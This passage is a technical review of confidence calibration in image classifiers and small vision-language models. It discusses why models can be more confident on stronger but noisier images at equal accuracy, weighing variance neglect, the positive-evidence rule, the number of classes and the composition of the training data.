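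These results suggest that the score ranks answers well, but a score can pass both tests and still have a confidence gap. Suppose the logit difference is 2 for both a clean image and a noisy one. If it reflects the probability of being right, both answers are equally likely to be right. If it reflects only the raw strength of the evidence, the answer about the noisy image is less likely to be right. Kumaran and colleagues point out that their experiment cannot separate these possibilities, because it never varies the reliability of the evidence independently of its strength. An overall-strength manipulation would vary the two independently.

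In their refusal test, a model's confidence ranked its answers well but underestimated how often they were right. They set the model to withhold its answer in the contrast task unless its estimated chance of being right was at least 60%. It withheld 87.7% of its answers. Of the few it kept, 99.95% were correct, but so were 91.2% of those it withheld, far above the 60% threshold.

### Fog and murky water

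*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) tested five small vision-language models on photographs with simulated fog or water. The models had to identify the object in a red box from four options. Visibility fell in eight steps from 250 metres to about 2 metres. In the thickest fog, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, but four of the models still had a mean confidence (the probability of the chosen option) of 0.68 to 0.84. For the fifth, SmolVLM2, confidence fell roughly in line with accuracy, but the model was underconfident on clear images.

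This experiment did not equalise accuracy either. Its main result is that confidence falls too little as images get harder, which is general overconfidence on hard images. But a model was sometimes about equally accurate at one level of fog and one level of water. The table gives the closest such match for each model, leaving out accuracies below 30% or above 94%.

| Model | Accuracy in fog | Accuracy in water | Confidence in fog | Confidence in water |
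|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Confidence in these pairs differed by at most 3 points, in no consistent direction. When the models could reply that the image was too unclear to decide, their refusal rates also differed by at most 3 points. So the type of haze made little difference at equal accuracy, even when the scores were badly wrong in both conditions. Gemma's scores, for example, were more than 45 points too high in both fog and water.

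This doesn't rule out a confidence gap like the one found in digit classifiers, because neither fog nor water combines a stronger signal with stronger noise. Both fade the object and cover it with a veil of light. The accuracy matches are also rough. Each model was tested on at most 1,000 images (400 for Qwen3-VL-4B), so sampling error alone could shift the accuracies by a few points.

These models' refusals can also depend on how the refusal option is worded. In fog with 7.8 metres of visibility, Qwen3-VL-2B chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" on 85% of questions but "I don't know" on 53%. A comparison of refusals at equal accuracy should therefore use the same wording in every condition, and preferably be repeated with other wordings.

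*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) examines whether a model can predict its own accuracy on each kind of task and image condition. It points out that when all models struggle with the same questions, a forecast of one model's accuracy can be right without using any information about that model. The same problem applies to classifiers' confidence scores. Matching accuracy separately for each model helps to expose it, because a score based on general difficulty will differ between two conditions that are equally hard for that model but not for most others.

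A proper test could add a second level of pixel noise to the contrast task of Kumaran and colleagues. For each model, the experimenter would find the contrast differences that give 75% accuracy in light and heavy noise, then compare mean confidence on new images. The experimenter would also need to check accuracy for each answer separately, because these models can strongly prefer one answer. In a task about the sizes of two circles, Qwen 2.5 would choose "below" only about 12.5% of the time when the circles were equal. If heavier noise strengthened such a preference, the model could make different mistakes at the two noise levels even if its overall accuracy were the same.

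## Tracing the gap to the network's internal evidence

Part of the confidence gap may arise because larger pixel values can produce larger differences between logits. Most image classifiers consist largely of weighted sums and an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If every number that goes into a weighted sum doubles, the sum doubles, and so does its ReLU. In a network with no other operations, doubling every pixel value therefore doubles every layer's output, including the logits. The largest logit is still the largest, so the label stays the same, but the differences between logits double. With two classes, doubling the margin between the logits from 1 to 2 raises the confidence score from 0.73 to 0.88.

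Doubling a faint image with light noise produces a strong image with heavy noise. A network of this kind would give both versions the same label, so accuracy would be equal in the two conditions without any search for contrasts that equalize it. The top softmax probability would still be higher for the strong version of every image.

Scaling would affect a confidence head differently, because doubling the input to its sigmoid pushes the score away from 0.5, so 0.6 becomes 0.69 but 0.4 becomes 0.31. In a ten-class task with 55% accuracy, many scores probably lie below 0.5, and scaling alone might barely change the average score. Scaling therefore explains a gap in softmax scores more easily than the 0.05 gap in the digit networks' confidence heads.

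### Why real networks scale only roughly

Most networks also contain biases, which are constants they add to the weighted sums regardless of the image. Suppose the image contributes 1 to the margin between two logits and the biases contribute 0.5. Doubling the image raises the margin from 1.5 to 2.5, which is less than double, and raises confidence from 0.82 to 0.92. If the biases contribute −1.5 instead, the margin goes from −0.5 to 0.5 and the predicted label changes.

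Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data and how to mitigate the problem*, proved a general result that allows for biases. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logits are a fixed linear function of the pixels plus a constant:

f(x) = Vx + a

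where x is the image, V holds one row of weights per class and a holds one constant per class. Multiply the image by a larger and larger factor α, and it eventually stays in a single region, where the logits are αVx + a. The first term keeps growing and the constants do not. For almost every starting image, the top probability therefore approaches 1, as long as no two classes have identical weights in a region. But this is a result about very large factors. It doesn't guarantee that merely doubling an image will raise confidence.

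Batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a layer's values, works much like a bias during testing. It subtracts a stored mean, divides by a stored standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. During training, it uses the current batch's mean and standard deviation instead. If someone tests a network in training mode by mistake, with strong and faint images in separate batches, batch normalisation rescales each batch by its own spread and removes much of the difference in strength.

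Pure scaling is at best a rough description of what happened in these networks. Webb and colleagues stored black as −1, so doubling a pixel's distance from black does not double its stored value. In their high-strength photographs, each pixel is about twice as far from black as in the low-strength ones, so a pixel at −0.8 moves to about −0.6. Doubling the stored value would give −1.6. For the digits, when signal and noise are doubled, clipping also limits the increase to a factor of about 1.3.

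In the single-grating task of *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, contrast tripled from 0.05 to 0.15 while accuracy stayed at about 70%, which allows a rough check. If grey counts as zero and no pixels are clipped, a network whose responses scale in proportion to its input would need exactly three times the noise to keep the same accuracy.

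| Network | Noise at contrast 0.05 | Noise at contrast 0.15 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 0.42 | 1.21 | 2.9 |
| VGG-19 | 0.32 | 0.715 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.29 | 0.607 | 2.1 |

All three networks had a confidence gap, although only the shallowest, with four layers, came close to perfect scaling. A network's logits can therefore grow with image strength even when its accuracy does not follow the scaling rule.

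### How the evidence changes with image strength

Shekhar and Rahnev also examined the evidence in their networks directly by recording the activation of the single output unit for every test image. For each network, they calculated the distance between the two classes' mean activations (the separation) and the average of the two classes' standard deviations (the spread).

In all nine combinations of task and network design, separation and spread were both larger at the highest strength level than at the lowest. Once each network's average is subtracted, strength accounts for 69% to 95% of the remaining variation in separation and 74% to 94% in spread. These percentages assume that the tests had 48 error degrees of freedom. The colour task gave the same result.

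These measurements come close to restating the confidence gap in different units. In a simple model where the evidence follows two normal distributions with equal spread, 70% accuracy puts the means 1.05 standard deviations apart. If accuracy stays the same, the separation can grow only if the spread grows in proportion. Because these networks' confidence depends only on how far the evidence lies from zero, average confidence can rise in this model only if both grow. Shekhar and Rahnev acknowledge that they do not explain why stronger images should change the evidence in this way. The scaling argument offers a partial explanation.

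The measurements are still useful because we can calculate how the evidence should be distributed in a network that is calibrated within conditions. In the earlier formula for the right score, the logit is 2μx/σ², with class means d′² apart and a standard deviation of d′. At 70% accuracy, the separation should therefore be 1.10 and the standard deviation 1.05, whatever the strength of the images. Plotting the logit distributions for the two conditions on the same axis would be a quick test, since the curves should coincide in a calibrated network.

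### Changing contrast and noise separately

Shekhar and Rahnev raised one image property at a time and held the other constant to find out which part of the manipulation affects the four-layer network's evidence.

| Task | Property raised | Separation | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight gratings | Contrast | Grew | Shrank |
| Eight gratings | Scatter of the tilts | Shrank | Grew |
| Two superimposed gratings | Contrast of the stronger grating | Grew | Shrank |
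| Two superimposed gratings | Contrast of the weaker grating | Shrank | Grew |
| One grating | Contrast | Grew | Grew |
| One grating | Pixel noise | Shrank | Grew |

In every task, only contrast (of the stronger grating, where there were two) increased the separation between the classes. Unless the two properties interact unexpectedly, contrast must therefore be why the classes move apart when both properties rise together. In the first two tasks, contrast alone reduced the spread, so the wider spread must come from the scatter or the competing grating.

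The single grating is the exception, because both contrast and noise widened its evidence distributions. One possible reason is that a stronger grating pushes more units above the ReLU threshold, letting more noise reach the output. Nobody seems to have tested this. The question matters because the single grating in pixel noise is the closest of the three tasks to the noisy digits and photographs.

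Shekhar and Rahnev conclude that contrast mainly affects the separation and that variability mainly affects the spread. Their statistics support the claim about contrast better than the claim about variability. For the single grating, the F statistic for noise was 764 for separation and 53 for spread. For the weaker of the two superimposed gratings, the values were 324 and 48. In both cases, the property that made the task harder changed the separation more consistently than the spread.

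### Variance neglect

Rahnev interprets these results as variance neglect, in which evidence becomes more variable in one condition and the system doesn't lower its confidence enough to compensate. These networks use the same sigmoid to convert evidence into confidence for every image. Evidence of 2 therefore always gives a score of 0.88, even though it is a less reliable sign of an image's class when it comes from a wider distribution.

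Rahnev and colleagues proposed variance neglect in 2011 to explain how attention affects people's judgements. Early versions assumed that people use the same confidence cut-offs however variable their internal evidence is. Critics then showed that people partly adjust their cut-offs, and Rahnev now argues that incomplete adjustment is enough to produce a gap.

In the earlier example with doubled evidence, complete neglect produced a gap of 10.5 points. With a partial adjustment in the high-strength condition, using sigmoid(0.75|x|), halfway between the network's own sigmoid(|x|) and the correct sigmoid(0.5|x|), the gap would still be about 6 points.

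Wider distributions can also reduce the effect of moving the cut-off between two answers. In the experiment by Herce Castañón and colleagues, people received a cue about which answer was more likely. The cue shifted their answers less when the display had high contrast and scattered tilts. The experimenters suggested that people fail to notice noise in their own thinking. Shekhar and Rahnev reproduced the effect without that assumption, in a simulation that moved the cut-off by the same amount in both conditions.

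In the doubled-evidence example, moving the cut-off from 0 to 0.5 changes the label of 17% of low-strength images but only 9% of high-strength ones. Adding a constant to a logit because one class is more common would have the same uneven effect.

Variance neglect describes well what these networks fail to do, but it does not explain why training failed to correct the fault. Having a single output value does not prevent a correction, because earlier layers could shrink that value whenever an image is noisy, and the training loss rewards accurate probabilities.

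### Does the network leave out evidence against its choice?

The positive-evidence rule is a rival explanation, since it also predicts higher confidence when both digits in a superimposed image get stronger.

Webb and colleagues tested this with 100 networks, each trained on two classes of digit. They superimposed a digit from each class and varied the two contrasts independently over 100 values each, which gave 10,000 combinations, all with a noise level of 1.5. They then compared how well three predictors accounted for each network's confidence across the combinations. The first was the balance of evidence, measured as the difference between the two contrasts. The second was the contrast of the chosen digit, which stands for the positive-evidence rule. The third was an ideal observer that applies Bayes' rule to a simplified version of the training images.

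| Predictor | Variance in confidence explained |
|---|---|
| Balance of evidence | 42% |
| Positive-evidence rule | 82% |
| Ideal observer | 89% |
| Average pattern across all the networks | 90% |

The last row is a practical ceiling. Networks differ, so even their average predicts an individual network imperfectly. The ideal observer almost reaches this ceiling.

The ideal observer uses all the evidence and fits the networks better than the positive-evidence rule does. The two make very similar predictions, so a close fit to the positive-evidence rule is weak evidence that a network uses it. Someone who compared only the first two predictors would probably conclude that the networks follow that rule.

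The comparison was not entirely even, because the ideal observer's predictions can curve while the first two predictors are straight-line functions of contrast. The only exception is a transformation of the confidence scores, which helped only the balance of evidence. A more flexible version of the balance rule might explain more than 42%. The predictors also use contrasts in the image, which may not be proportional to the evidence inside the network.

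### One internal variable for label and confidence

Webb and colleagues therefore also examined the 100 numbers that the encoder passes to both heads. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of numbers varies most. In the two-class digit networks, two directions accounted for more than 97% of the variation.

The first component almost completely determined the label output (R² = 0.99). It was negative for one digit, positive for the other and near zero for ambiguous images. The second component predicted the confidence score (R² = 0.90) and was roughly the absolute value of the first (R² = 0.86), so it is high whether the first is −3 or +3. Confidence therefore mostly reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between the two digits.

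This is hard to reconcile with a rule that ignores contrary evidence. To follow such a rule, the network would need separate values for "4" and "6", so that the confidence head could use one and drop the other. In a single signed value, evidence for a 4 is also evidence against a 6. Webb and colleagues also found that the absolute value of the first component already shows a confidence gap, so the gap must be present before the confidence head computes anything.

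About 14% of the variation in the second component is unrelated to the size of the first, and that part could carry information about noise. Webb and colleagues also report that the second component predicts whether a label is right with 88% accuracy, but predicting "right" for every image would do about as well, because the labels themselves seem to have been right about 88% of the time.

Another of their tests shows how a network can appear to follow the positive-evidence rule when it doesn't. Peters and colleagues had used people's brain recordings to estimate how much evidence there was that a picture showed a face and how much that it showed a house. The difference between the two amounts predicted people's choices better than the evidence for the chosen answer alone. But the evidence for the chosen answer predicted their confidence about as well as the difference did, as if the contrary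 evidence added nothing.

Webb and colleagues repeated this analysis on their network. When they estimated the evidence from all 11,236 units, they found the same pattern as in people. When they used only the encoder's last layer, the difference in evidence better predicted both labels and confidence. They suspect that the analysis of all units did not combine them in the best way because there were so many. Researchers looking for the positive-evidence rule inside a classifier should therefore start with the layer that feeds its output.

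### Evidence from people

Rahnev gives a simple counterexample to the positive-evidence rule. People see two circles of dots and decide which has more. In one condition the circles contain 100 and 80 dots, and in the other, 100 and 99. The second choice is far harder, and people are less confident about it. But the rule predicts higher confidence, because the circle they choose tends to produce a larger internal value when both circles have about 100 dots.

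Rahnev simulated this by giving each circle an internal value that varied around its true number of dots with a standard deviation of 15.

| | 100 and 80 dots | 100 and 99 dots |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 83% | 52% |
| High confidence if the larger value is above 110 | 27% | 43% |
| High confidence if the two values differ by more than 15 | 64% | 48% |

As accuracy falls, confidence based on the larger value alone goes up, while confidence based on the difference goes down, as it does in people. The example rules out a strict version of the rule, in which contrary evidence has no influence. A milder version, in which contrary evidence counts for less, could still give the right order.

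More detailed comparisons have mostly gone against the rule as well. Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, asked 60 people to identify noisy handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and rate their confidence. They fed the digits to RTNet, a network that adds up noisy evidence for each digit until one total reaches a threshold. They tried seven ways of turning those totals into confidence, and the difference between the two highest totals matched people's ratings best. Its AIC, a measure of fit for which lower is better, was on average 59 points lower than that of the positive-evidence rule and 70 lower than that of softmax. It beat the runner-up by 12 points, which by their calculation made it 337 times more likely than the runner-up.

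All seven methods wrongly predicted that participants would be more confident when told to be accurate than when told to be fast. The results concern human confidence, so they do not show which computation a trained classifier uses.

In one task, people give *more* weight to the evidence against their choice. Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025), in *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, reanalysed nine datasets from 176 people who had judged whether eight coloured shapes were redder or bluer on average. In a mostly red display, confidence depended more on the bluish shapes than on the red ones. They favour the explanation that people are most sensitive to colours near the boundary between red and blue, since the bluish shapes in a mostly red display are closest to that boundary.

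They checked this by moving the color boundary. Thirty-two people saw the same purple displays twice, once when choosing between blue and purple and once when choosing between purple and red. The change of context altered how individual shapes affected confidence, which a permanent habit of ignoring contrary evidence could not explain.

### When there are many possible answers

Kozyra and colleagues argue that giving more weight to evidence for the chosen answer can be correct if there are many possible answers. Their model has k classes, each with its own evidence value. The values vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of μ for the true class and 0 for all the others. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives this probability for the chosen class a:

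c = exp(μxₐ) / (exp(μx₁) + exp(μx₂) + … + exp(μxₖ))

This is the softmax function applied to the evidence multiplied by μ. The same formula gives a probability pᵢ for each rival class i.

A small increase in the evidence for the chosen class raises c at a rate of μc(1 − c). The same increase in the evidence for one rival lowers c at a rate of μcpᵢ. The ratio of the two rates is (1 − c)/pᵢ, the probability of all the rivals together divided by the probability of that one rival. Kozyra and colleagues use the logarithm of this ratio to measure the asymmetry:

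asymmetry = log(1 + Σ exp(μ(xⱼ − xᵢ)))

where the sum covers every class j except the chosen class a and the rival i. With two classes there is nothing to sum, so the asymmetry is log 1, or 0. With more classes, every extra rival adds a positive term. If all the rivals have equal evidence, each of the k − 2 terms is 1 and the formula reduces to log(k − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes.

For example, suppose a digit classifier gives its chosen digit a probability of 0.55 and each of the nine others 0.05. A small increase in the evidence for the chosen digit takes probability from all nine rivals. The same increase for one rival mainly affects that rival, which had a probability of only 0.05, so it changes confidence only one-ninth as much.

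The model also predicts that the asymmetry will reverse when the task is to choose the *weakest* option. Sepulveda and colleagues found such a reversal in 2020 when they asked people to pick the circle with fewer dots, as Kozyra and colleagues point out. Fixed properties of the images or long experience with them can't easily explain the asymmetry, because changing the instructions was enough to reverse it.

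But the asymmetry does not necessarily produce a confidence gap, because the formula compares the chosen class with one rival at a time. If the evidence for all k classes rises by the same amount, the increases cancel and confidence stays the same. The model predicts a change when only some classes gain evidence. For instance, superimposing a stronger 4 on a stronger 6 raises the evidence for those two digits relative to the other eight, so confidence in the chosen digit rises.

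For images that combine a stronger signal with stronger noise, the model predicts no gap unless the observer is also wrong about something. An observer who applies Bayes' rule correctly and knows how noisy each condition is has an average confidence equal to its accuracy in both conditions, whether there are two classes or ten.

One possible error, variance neglect, is using the same μ for evidence of different reliability. Another is assigning probability to answers that the task doesn't allow. In the main simulations by Kozyra and colleagues, the observer has to choose between two classes but spreads its probability over as many as ten. With μ set to 1, it chooses correctly about 76% of the time however many extra classes it includes, but its confidence falls as their number grows. A classifier trained and tested on the same set of classes doesn't make the second error.

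### Networks with two to ten digit classes

Kozyra and colleagues then tested the effect of the number of classes by training each digit network on a random selection of two to ten digits. The confidence gap at 55% accuracy grew with the number of classes (p = .005 for the interaction). A curve that rises quickly and then levels off fitted this growth better than a straight line, by 14 points on BIC, a measure of fit similar to AIC. The formula has the same general shape, since log(k − 1) changes more from two classes to three than from nine to ten.

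The difficulty with the 55% target is that two-class networks are then mostly guessing, so their gap might be small for that reason alone.

The controls relevant to this objection are in Appendix H, where Kozyra and colleagues changed the accuracy target in two ways. Appendix G instead covers which part of the network is responsible for the effect.

| Accuracy target | Two classes | Ten classes | Does the gap grow with the number of classes? |
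|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 55% | Yes (p = .005) |
| Higher, same for all | 65% | 65% | Yes (p < .001) |
| Higher still, same for all | 75% | 75% | Yes (p < .001) |
| Halfway from chance to perfect | 75% | 55% | Yes (p < .001) |

The last row addresses the objection most directly, because every network is equally far from chance in relative terms. But as Kozyra and colleagues point out, absolute accuracy then falls as the number of classes rises. No single experiment can hold both absolute accuracy and relative distance from chance constant. The effect appears whichever one they hold constant, so closeness to chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

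But the effect is small. In the halfway test, their fitted model implies a gap of about 4.0 points with two classes and 5.4 points with ten. If the asymmetry in the formula were the only cause, the gap with two classes would be zero. Shekhar and Rahnev's networks also had only two classes and showed a gap in every task.

Appendix G provides similar evidence. Kozyra and colleagues trained encoders on different numbers of digits, froze them, and then trained new classification and confidence heads on a chosen number of digits. With an encoder trained on all ten digits, the confidence gap grew as the heads were trained on more digits. With heads trained on only two digits, confidence still averaged 0.72 in the high-strength condition and 0.70 in the low-strength one. The gap for these two-digit heads shrank slightly when the encoder had been trained on more digits.

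They conclude that the effect of the number of classes comes mainly from the heads. The encoder also plays some part, because training it on more digits enlarged the gap even when they fixed the heads at six digits. They caution that no component of the network corresponds directly to a component of their mathematical model.

Extra classes most likely enlarge a gap that already exists for another reason. Variance neglect is the best candidate, since it can produce a gap with any number of classes. Kozyra and colleagues did not report how far the evidence distributions moved apart or widened as they added digits. Measuring this in networks with two and ten classes would show whether the larger gap comes from a greater change in the evidence or from the way the heads convert that evidence into confidence.

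## How the training images set the size and direction of the gap

A digit classifier can have a large confidence gap, no gap or a reversed one, depending on the contrast and noise of its training images. Webb and colleagues showed this by training 100 networks in each of four regimes. For each regime, they searched again for two equally hard test conditions, one at noise level 1 and the other at noise level 2, with a target accuracy of 55% in both.

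| What varied in training | Contrast | Noise | Did training cover the test conditions? | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast and noise (standard) | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Yes, at the two ends of the noise range | 0.05 |
| Contrast only | 0.1 to 1 | 1.5 | No, both noise levels were new | 0.27 |
| Noise only | 0.5 | 1 to 2 | No, at least one contrast was new | Reversed |
| Both, in a fixed ratio | 0.1 to 1 | 3.75 times the contrast | Yes, almost exactly | None detected |

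The reversed gap's p-value of 4.8 × 10⁻³⁵ implies a mean about 1.9 times its standard deviation across networks, compared with 1.2 for the standard gap. In the fixed-ratio regime the p-value was 0.31, so there may still have been a gap, but it was probably below 0.015 if its standard error was close to the 0.004 and 0.005 found in the first two regimes.

### What predicts a mistake in each regime

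These results make sense if a network's confidence depends on whatever best predicted its mistakes in training. The standard test pair (contrast 0.27 in noise of 1, contrast 0.54 in noise of 2) is an example, though the matched contrasts in the other regimes may have been somewhat different.

When only contrast varied in training, the noise was always 1.5, so the noise level could not help the network predict its mistakes. Digits with a contrast of 0.54 are easier to label in noise of 1.5 than in noise of 2, so the network should have labelled them with more than 55% accuracy in training. Digits with a contrast of 0.27 are harder to label in noise of 1.5 than in noise of 1, so its accuracy on those should have been below 55%. A network that bases its confidence on contrast will be overconfident about the high-contrast test digits and underconfident about the low-contrast ones, and the two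 errors add up to a large gap.

When only noise varied, every training digit had a contrast of 0.5. At a noise level of 1, that was nearly twice the contrast of the faint test digits in the same noise, so training images with light noise were easy to classify. At a noise level of 2, the training digits were about as hard to classify as the strong test digits. A network that bases its confidence on the noise level will therefore be far too confident about faint digits in light noise and have roughly the right confidence about strong digits in heavy noise, which reverses the gap.

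In the fixed-ratio regime, contrast divided by noise was always 0.267, almost the same as in the test pair (0.27). Strong and faint digits were about equally hard throughout training, so neither contrast nor noise predicted mistakes. Confidence could depend only on other things, such as how clear the handwriting was.

In the standard regime, the network needs to weigh contrast against noise. Contrast varied tenfold and noise only twofold, so contrast accounts for about 90% of the variation in the logarithm of their ratio. A network that measured contrast well and noise badly would get most of its scores nearly right, but it would do badly on this test pair. Training digits at each contrast came with noise from 1 to 2, but the test digits with a contrast of 0.27 all have noise of 1, and those with a contrast of 0.54 all have noise of 2. Confidence that reflects the average over training noise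 levels will therefore be too low at the lower contrast and too high at the higher one.

The width of the ranges is probably not the whole explanation. Kozyra and colleagues report training with noise from 0 to 2, which should make noise a more useful cue, but their ten-digit networks still had a gap of about 5 points.

Scaling, the tendency of larger pixel values to produce larger logits, cannot by itself explain the results in the table. It would raise confidence for stronger images regardless of training, yet the same network design produced a reversed gap when only noise varied in training. Training evidently determines how much a network corrects for strength, and can make it overcorrect. This also helps explain variance neglect, because a network trained at a constant noise level does not learn from that training to lower its confidence when noise increases.

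### An ideal observer with two numbers per image

Webb and colleagues compared their networks with an ideal observer, a mathematical model that makes the best possible use of the information it receives. Applying Bayes' rule directly to an image's 1,024 pixels is impractical, so they compressed each image to two numbers with a pair of neural networks called a denoising variational autoencoder.

The first network, the encoder, turns an image into a mean and a variance for each of the two numbers, and the program draws the numbers at random from the corresponding normal distributions. The second network, the decoder, uses them to rebuild the image without its noise. The training loss is the squared error of the rebuilt pixels plus a penalty:

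½ Σ (m² + s² − log s² − 1)

where m and s² are the mean and variance for each number. The penalty is zero when m is 0 and s² is 1. An image's code can move away from these defaults only if this improves the rebuilt picture enough to pay for the penalty, so the two numbers end up holding what matters most for reconstruction.

Webb and colleagues trained 100 autoencoders on images of two digit classes, with the standard ranges of contrast and noise. They then fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution to each class's points. With equally common classes, Bayes' rule gives

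P(class 1 | z) = p₁(z) / (p₁(z) + p₂(z))

where z is the pair of numbers and p₁ and p₂ are the two fitted densities. The observer chooses the more probable class and reports its probability as confidence.

This observer uses all the contrary evidence, but it still had a confidence gap. With accuracy matched at 75%, it was more confident about images with a contrast of 0.36 and a noise level of 2 than about images with a contrast of 0.21 and a noise level of 1. It was also more confident when both superimposed digits were stronger. It reproduced the crossover in which d′ rises while meta-d′ falls for one answer.

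These effects arise because the two classes' fitted distributions are elongated and their long axes point in different directions. Each distribution has 2.44 times as much variance along its long axis as along its short one, and the two long axes are about 51° apart. When the training digits all had the same contrast, the distributions were about as elongated (a ratio of 2.57), but their long axes were only 11° apart.

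Images of 4s and 6s at different contrasts can be pictured as a V. Very faint digits all look like noise, so faint 4s and 6s lie close together at the point. As contrast rises, the 4s move out along one arm and the 6s along the other. Images far out along either arm are easy to classify.

A simplified case shows why the angle matters. Put the long axes at right angles, and let x be the evidence for class 1 and y the evidence for class 2. Each class has a mean of m and a variance of a on its own axis, and a mean of 0 and a variance of b on the other. The logarithm of the odds in favour of class 1 is then

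(x − y) × [m/a + ½(1/b − 1/a)(x + y)]

If a equals b, confidence depends only on the difference x − y, not on the total evidence x + y. If a is larger than b, the same difference justifies more confidence when the total is larger. With m and b at 1 and a at 2.44, evidence of 1 against 0 gives a confidence of 0.67, and evidence of 2 against 1 gives 0.79. The total has no effect when the two classes have parallel axes and equal spreads, because their variances are then the same in every direction.

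The observer is ideal only given the two numbers and nothing else. The decoder has to reproduce the digit's contrast and leave out the noise, so training rewards the encoder for recording contrast but rewards it little for recording the noise level. The observer's gap is therefore the gap that results from correct reasoning when much of the information about noise is missing.

### Would a perfect confidence score have a gap?

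Webb and colleagues describe the networks' bias as rational. The following argument, which is not theirs, puts a limit on that claim.

Suppose a confidence score equals the probability that the label is right given the whole image. Suppose too that the image reveals which condition it comes from. Knowing the condition then adds nothing to the image, and for any condition S,

average of P(right | image) over the images in S = P(right | S)

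For a perfect confidence score, mean confidence in each condition equals accuracy in that condition, so two conditions with equal accuracy must have equal mean confidence. The same reasoning applies to answers that share a score, so a perfect confidence score is calibrated within each condition.

If the image did not reveal its condition, even a perfect confidence score could have a gap. In the earlier two-class illustration, for example, the score depended only on the evidence value, and recalibrating it on the pooled images left a mismatch between the conditions.

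Training also has to cover the image condition, because a network can give the right confidence scores to every kind of image in its training set and still give wrong scores to other kinds. The gap of 0.27 and the reversed gap both arose on combinations of contrast and noise that were missing from training, so they could occur even if the training images were learned perfectly. Language models show a similar limit. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that confidence training made models' confidence track accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on distant questions confidence instead tracked how consistently a model gave the same answer.

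A test condition missing from training can't explain the gap of 0.05 under standard training, which included both conditions. Whether a perfect confidence score would avoid this gap depends on how accurately the noise level can be inferred from an image.

### Can a network measure the noise in one image?

Noise is easy to measure because it affects every pixel. An estimate of the standard deviation of normal noise from n independent pixels with the same average brightness has a relative error of about 1/√(2n). With 400 pixels, the error is about 3.5%, which is small compared with the twofold difference between the two test conditions.

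Clipping distorts the noise in these digits, but the noise level is still detectable. If the noise levels are standard deviations, a black background pixel turns fully white 2.3% of the time at level 1 and 15.9% of the time at level 2. Among 400 background pixels, about 9 would be white at level 1 and about 63 at level 2, so counting white pixels would distinguish the two conditions almost every time. If the levels are variances, about 31 pixels would be white at level 2, which is still enough to distinguish most images.

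Trained networks can also estimate how noisy an image is. *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues, 2026) compared networks that remove noise from photographs of faces and bedrooms. Networks that were not given the noise level removed noise as well as those that were. A separate small network estimated the noise level almost perfectly from a single image.

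Kadkhodaie and colleagues proved that such estimates become accurate when an image has many more pixels than the number of dimensions needed to describe the clean images. Up to a constant factor, the mean squared relative error of the estimate of 1/σ² is at most

1/d + k²/d²

where σ is the noise level, d the number of pixels and k a measure of how varied the clean images are. Their photographs had 80 × 80 pixels and unclipped noise, so the digits are a harder case. Still, ordinary methods also do well on single images. According to *Reconstruction-Aware Distribution Matching for Inverse Problems with Unpaired Data* (2026), standard estimators report errors of a few percent on natural photographs.

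Contrast is harder to measure than noise because it affects only the inked pixels, whose positions vary from digit to digit. Uncertainty about contrast should shift the gap in the opposite direction. About 81% of the standard training digits in noise of 1 had a contrast above 0.27, so an observer unsure of the contrast would tend to overestimate it for the faint test digits and be too confident about them. The strong test digits' contrast of 0.54 lies near the middle of the training range, so errors in either direction would roughly cancel.

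The standard gap therefore most likely arises because the encoder discards some of the information about noise, or because training ends before the network learns to use it. The two-class networks give some support to the first explanation, since their encoder output recorded little besides which digit an image resembled and how strongly. Training a small model to predict the noise level from the encoder's output would test this more directly. If the model succeeded, that would mean the confidence head receives the information but fails to use it.

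### Why training might stop short

A small gap barely raises a network's training loss. Suppose every image in both conditions has a 55% chance of being labelled correctly, but the scores are 0.575 for strong digits and 0.525 for faint ones. The average confidence loss is then only about 0.0013 above its minimum of 0.688. Images like those in the test pair also make up a small part of the training set, and the digit networks trained for only five epochs. The optimiser may therefore have done little to correct the last few points of the gap.

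*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that supports the idea that a gap means the loss could still fall. If a small network can pick out a group of images whose scores are too high, joining it to the main network makes it possible to lower those scores, which reduces the loss. The loss starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so making networks larger can reduce it substantially only a limited number of times. For most other sizes, a network with nearly the lowest possible loss must be close to calibrated on every group that a small network could pick out.

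The theorem applies to a network with n nodes whose squared loss is within ε of the minimum for that size. For every group that a k-node network can identify, the n-node network's average error on the group, multiplied by the group's share of the images, is at most √(α + ε). This holds for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n. The theorem holds even if the network is too small to express the true probabilities, and a version of it covers cross-entropy.

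The guarantee is too loose to rule out a gap of 5 points in a digit network. If scores are off by 0.025 for a tenth of the training images, the product is 0.0025, and ruling out an error that small requires an α of at most 0.00000625. With k at 100, the theorem then allows about 16 million exceptional sizes, while the digit networks have only about 11,000 units. The theorem also concerns the lowest loss a network of a given size could reach, and Błasiok and colleagues stress that it doesn't cover the methods people use to train networks.

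### The case for calling the bias rational

Webb and colleagues do not require a "rational" confidence strategy to be perfectly calibrated in every condition. They argue that a strategy can be "globally optimal" across everything a person or network has experienced even if it is wrong for one pair of test conditions. In their view, matching accuracy creates an unusual situation in which image strength, normally a useful cue, stops being informative.

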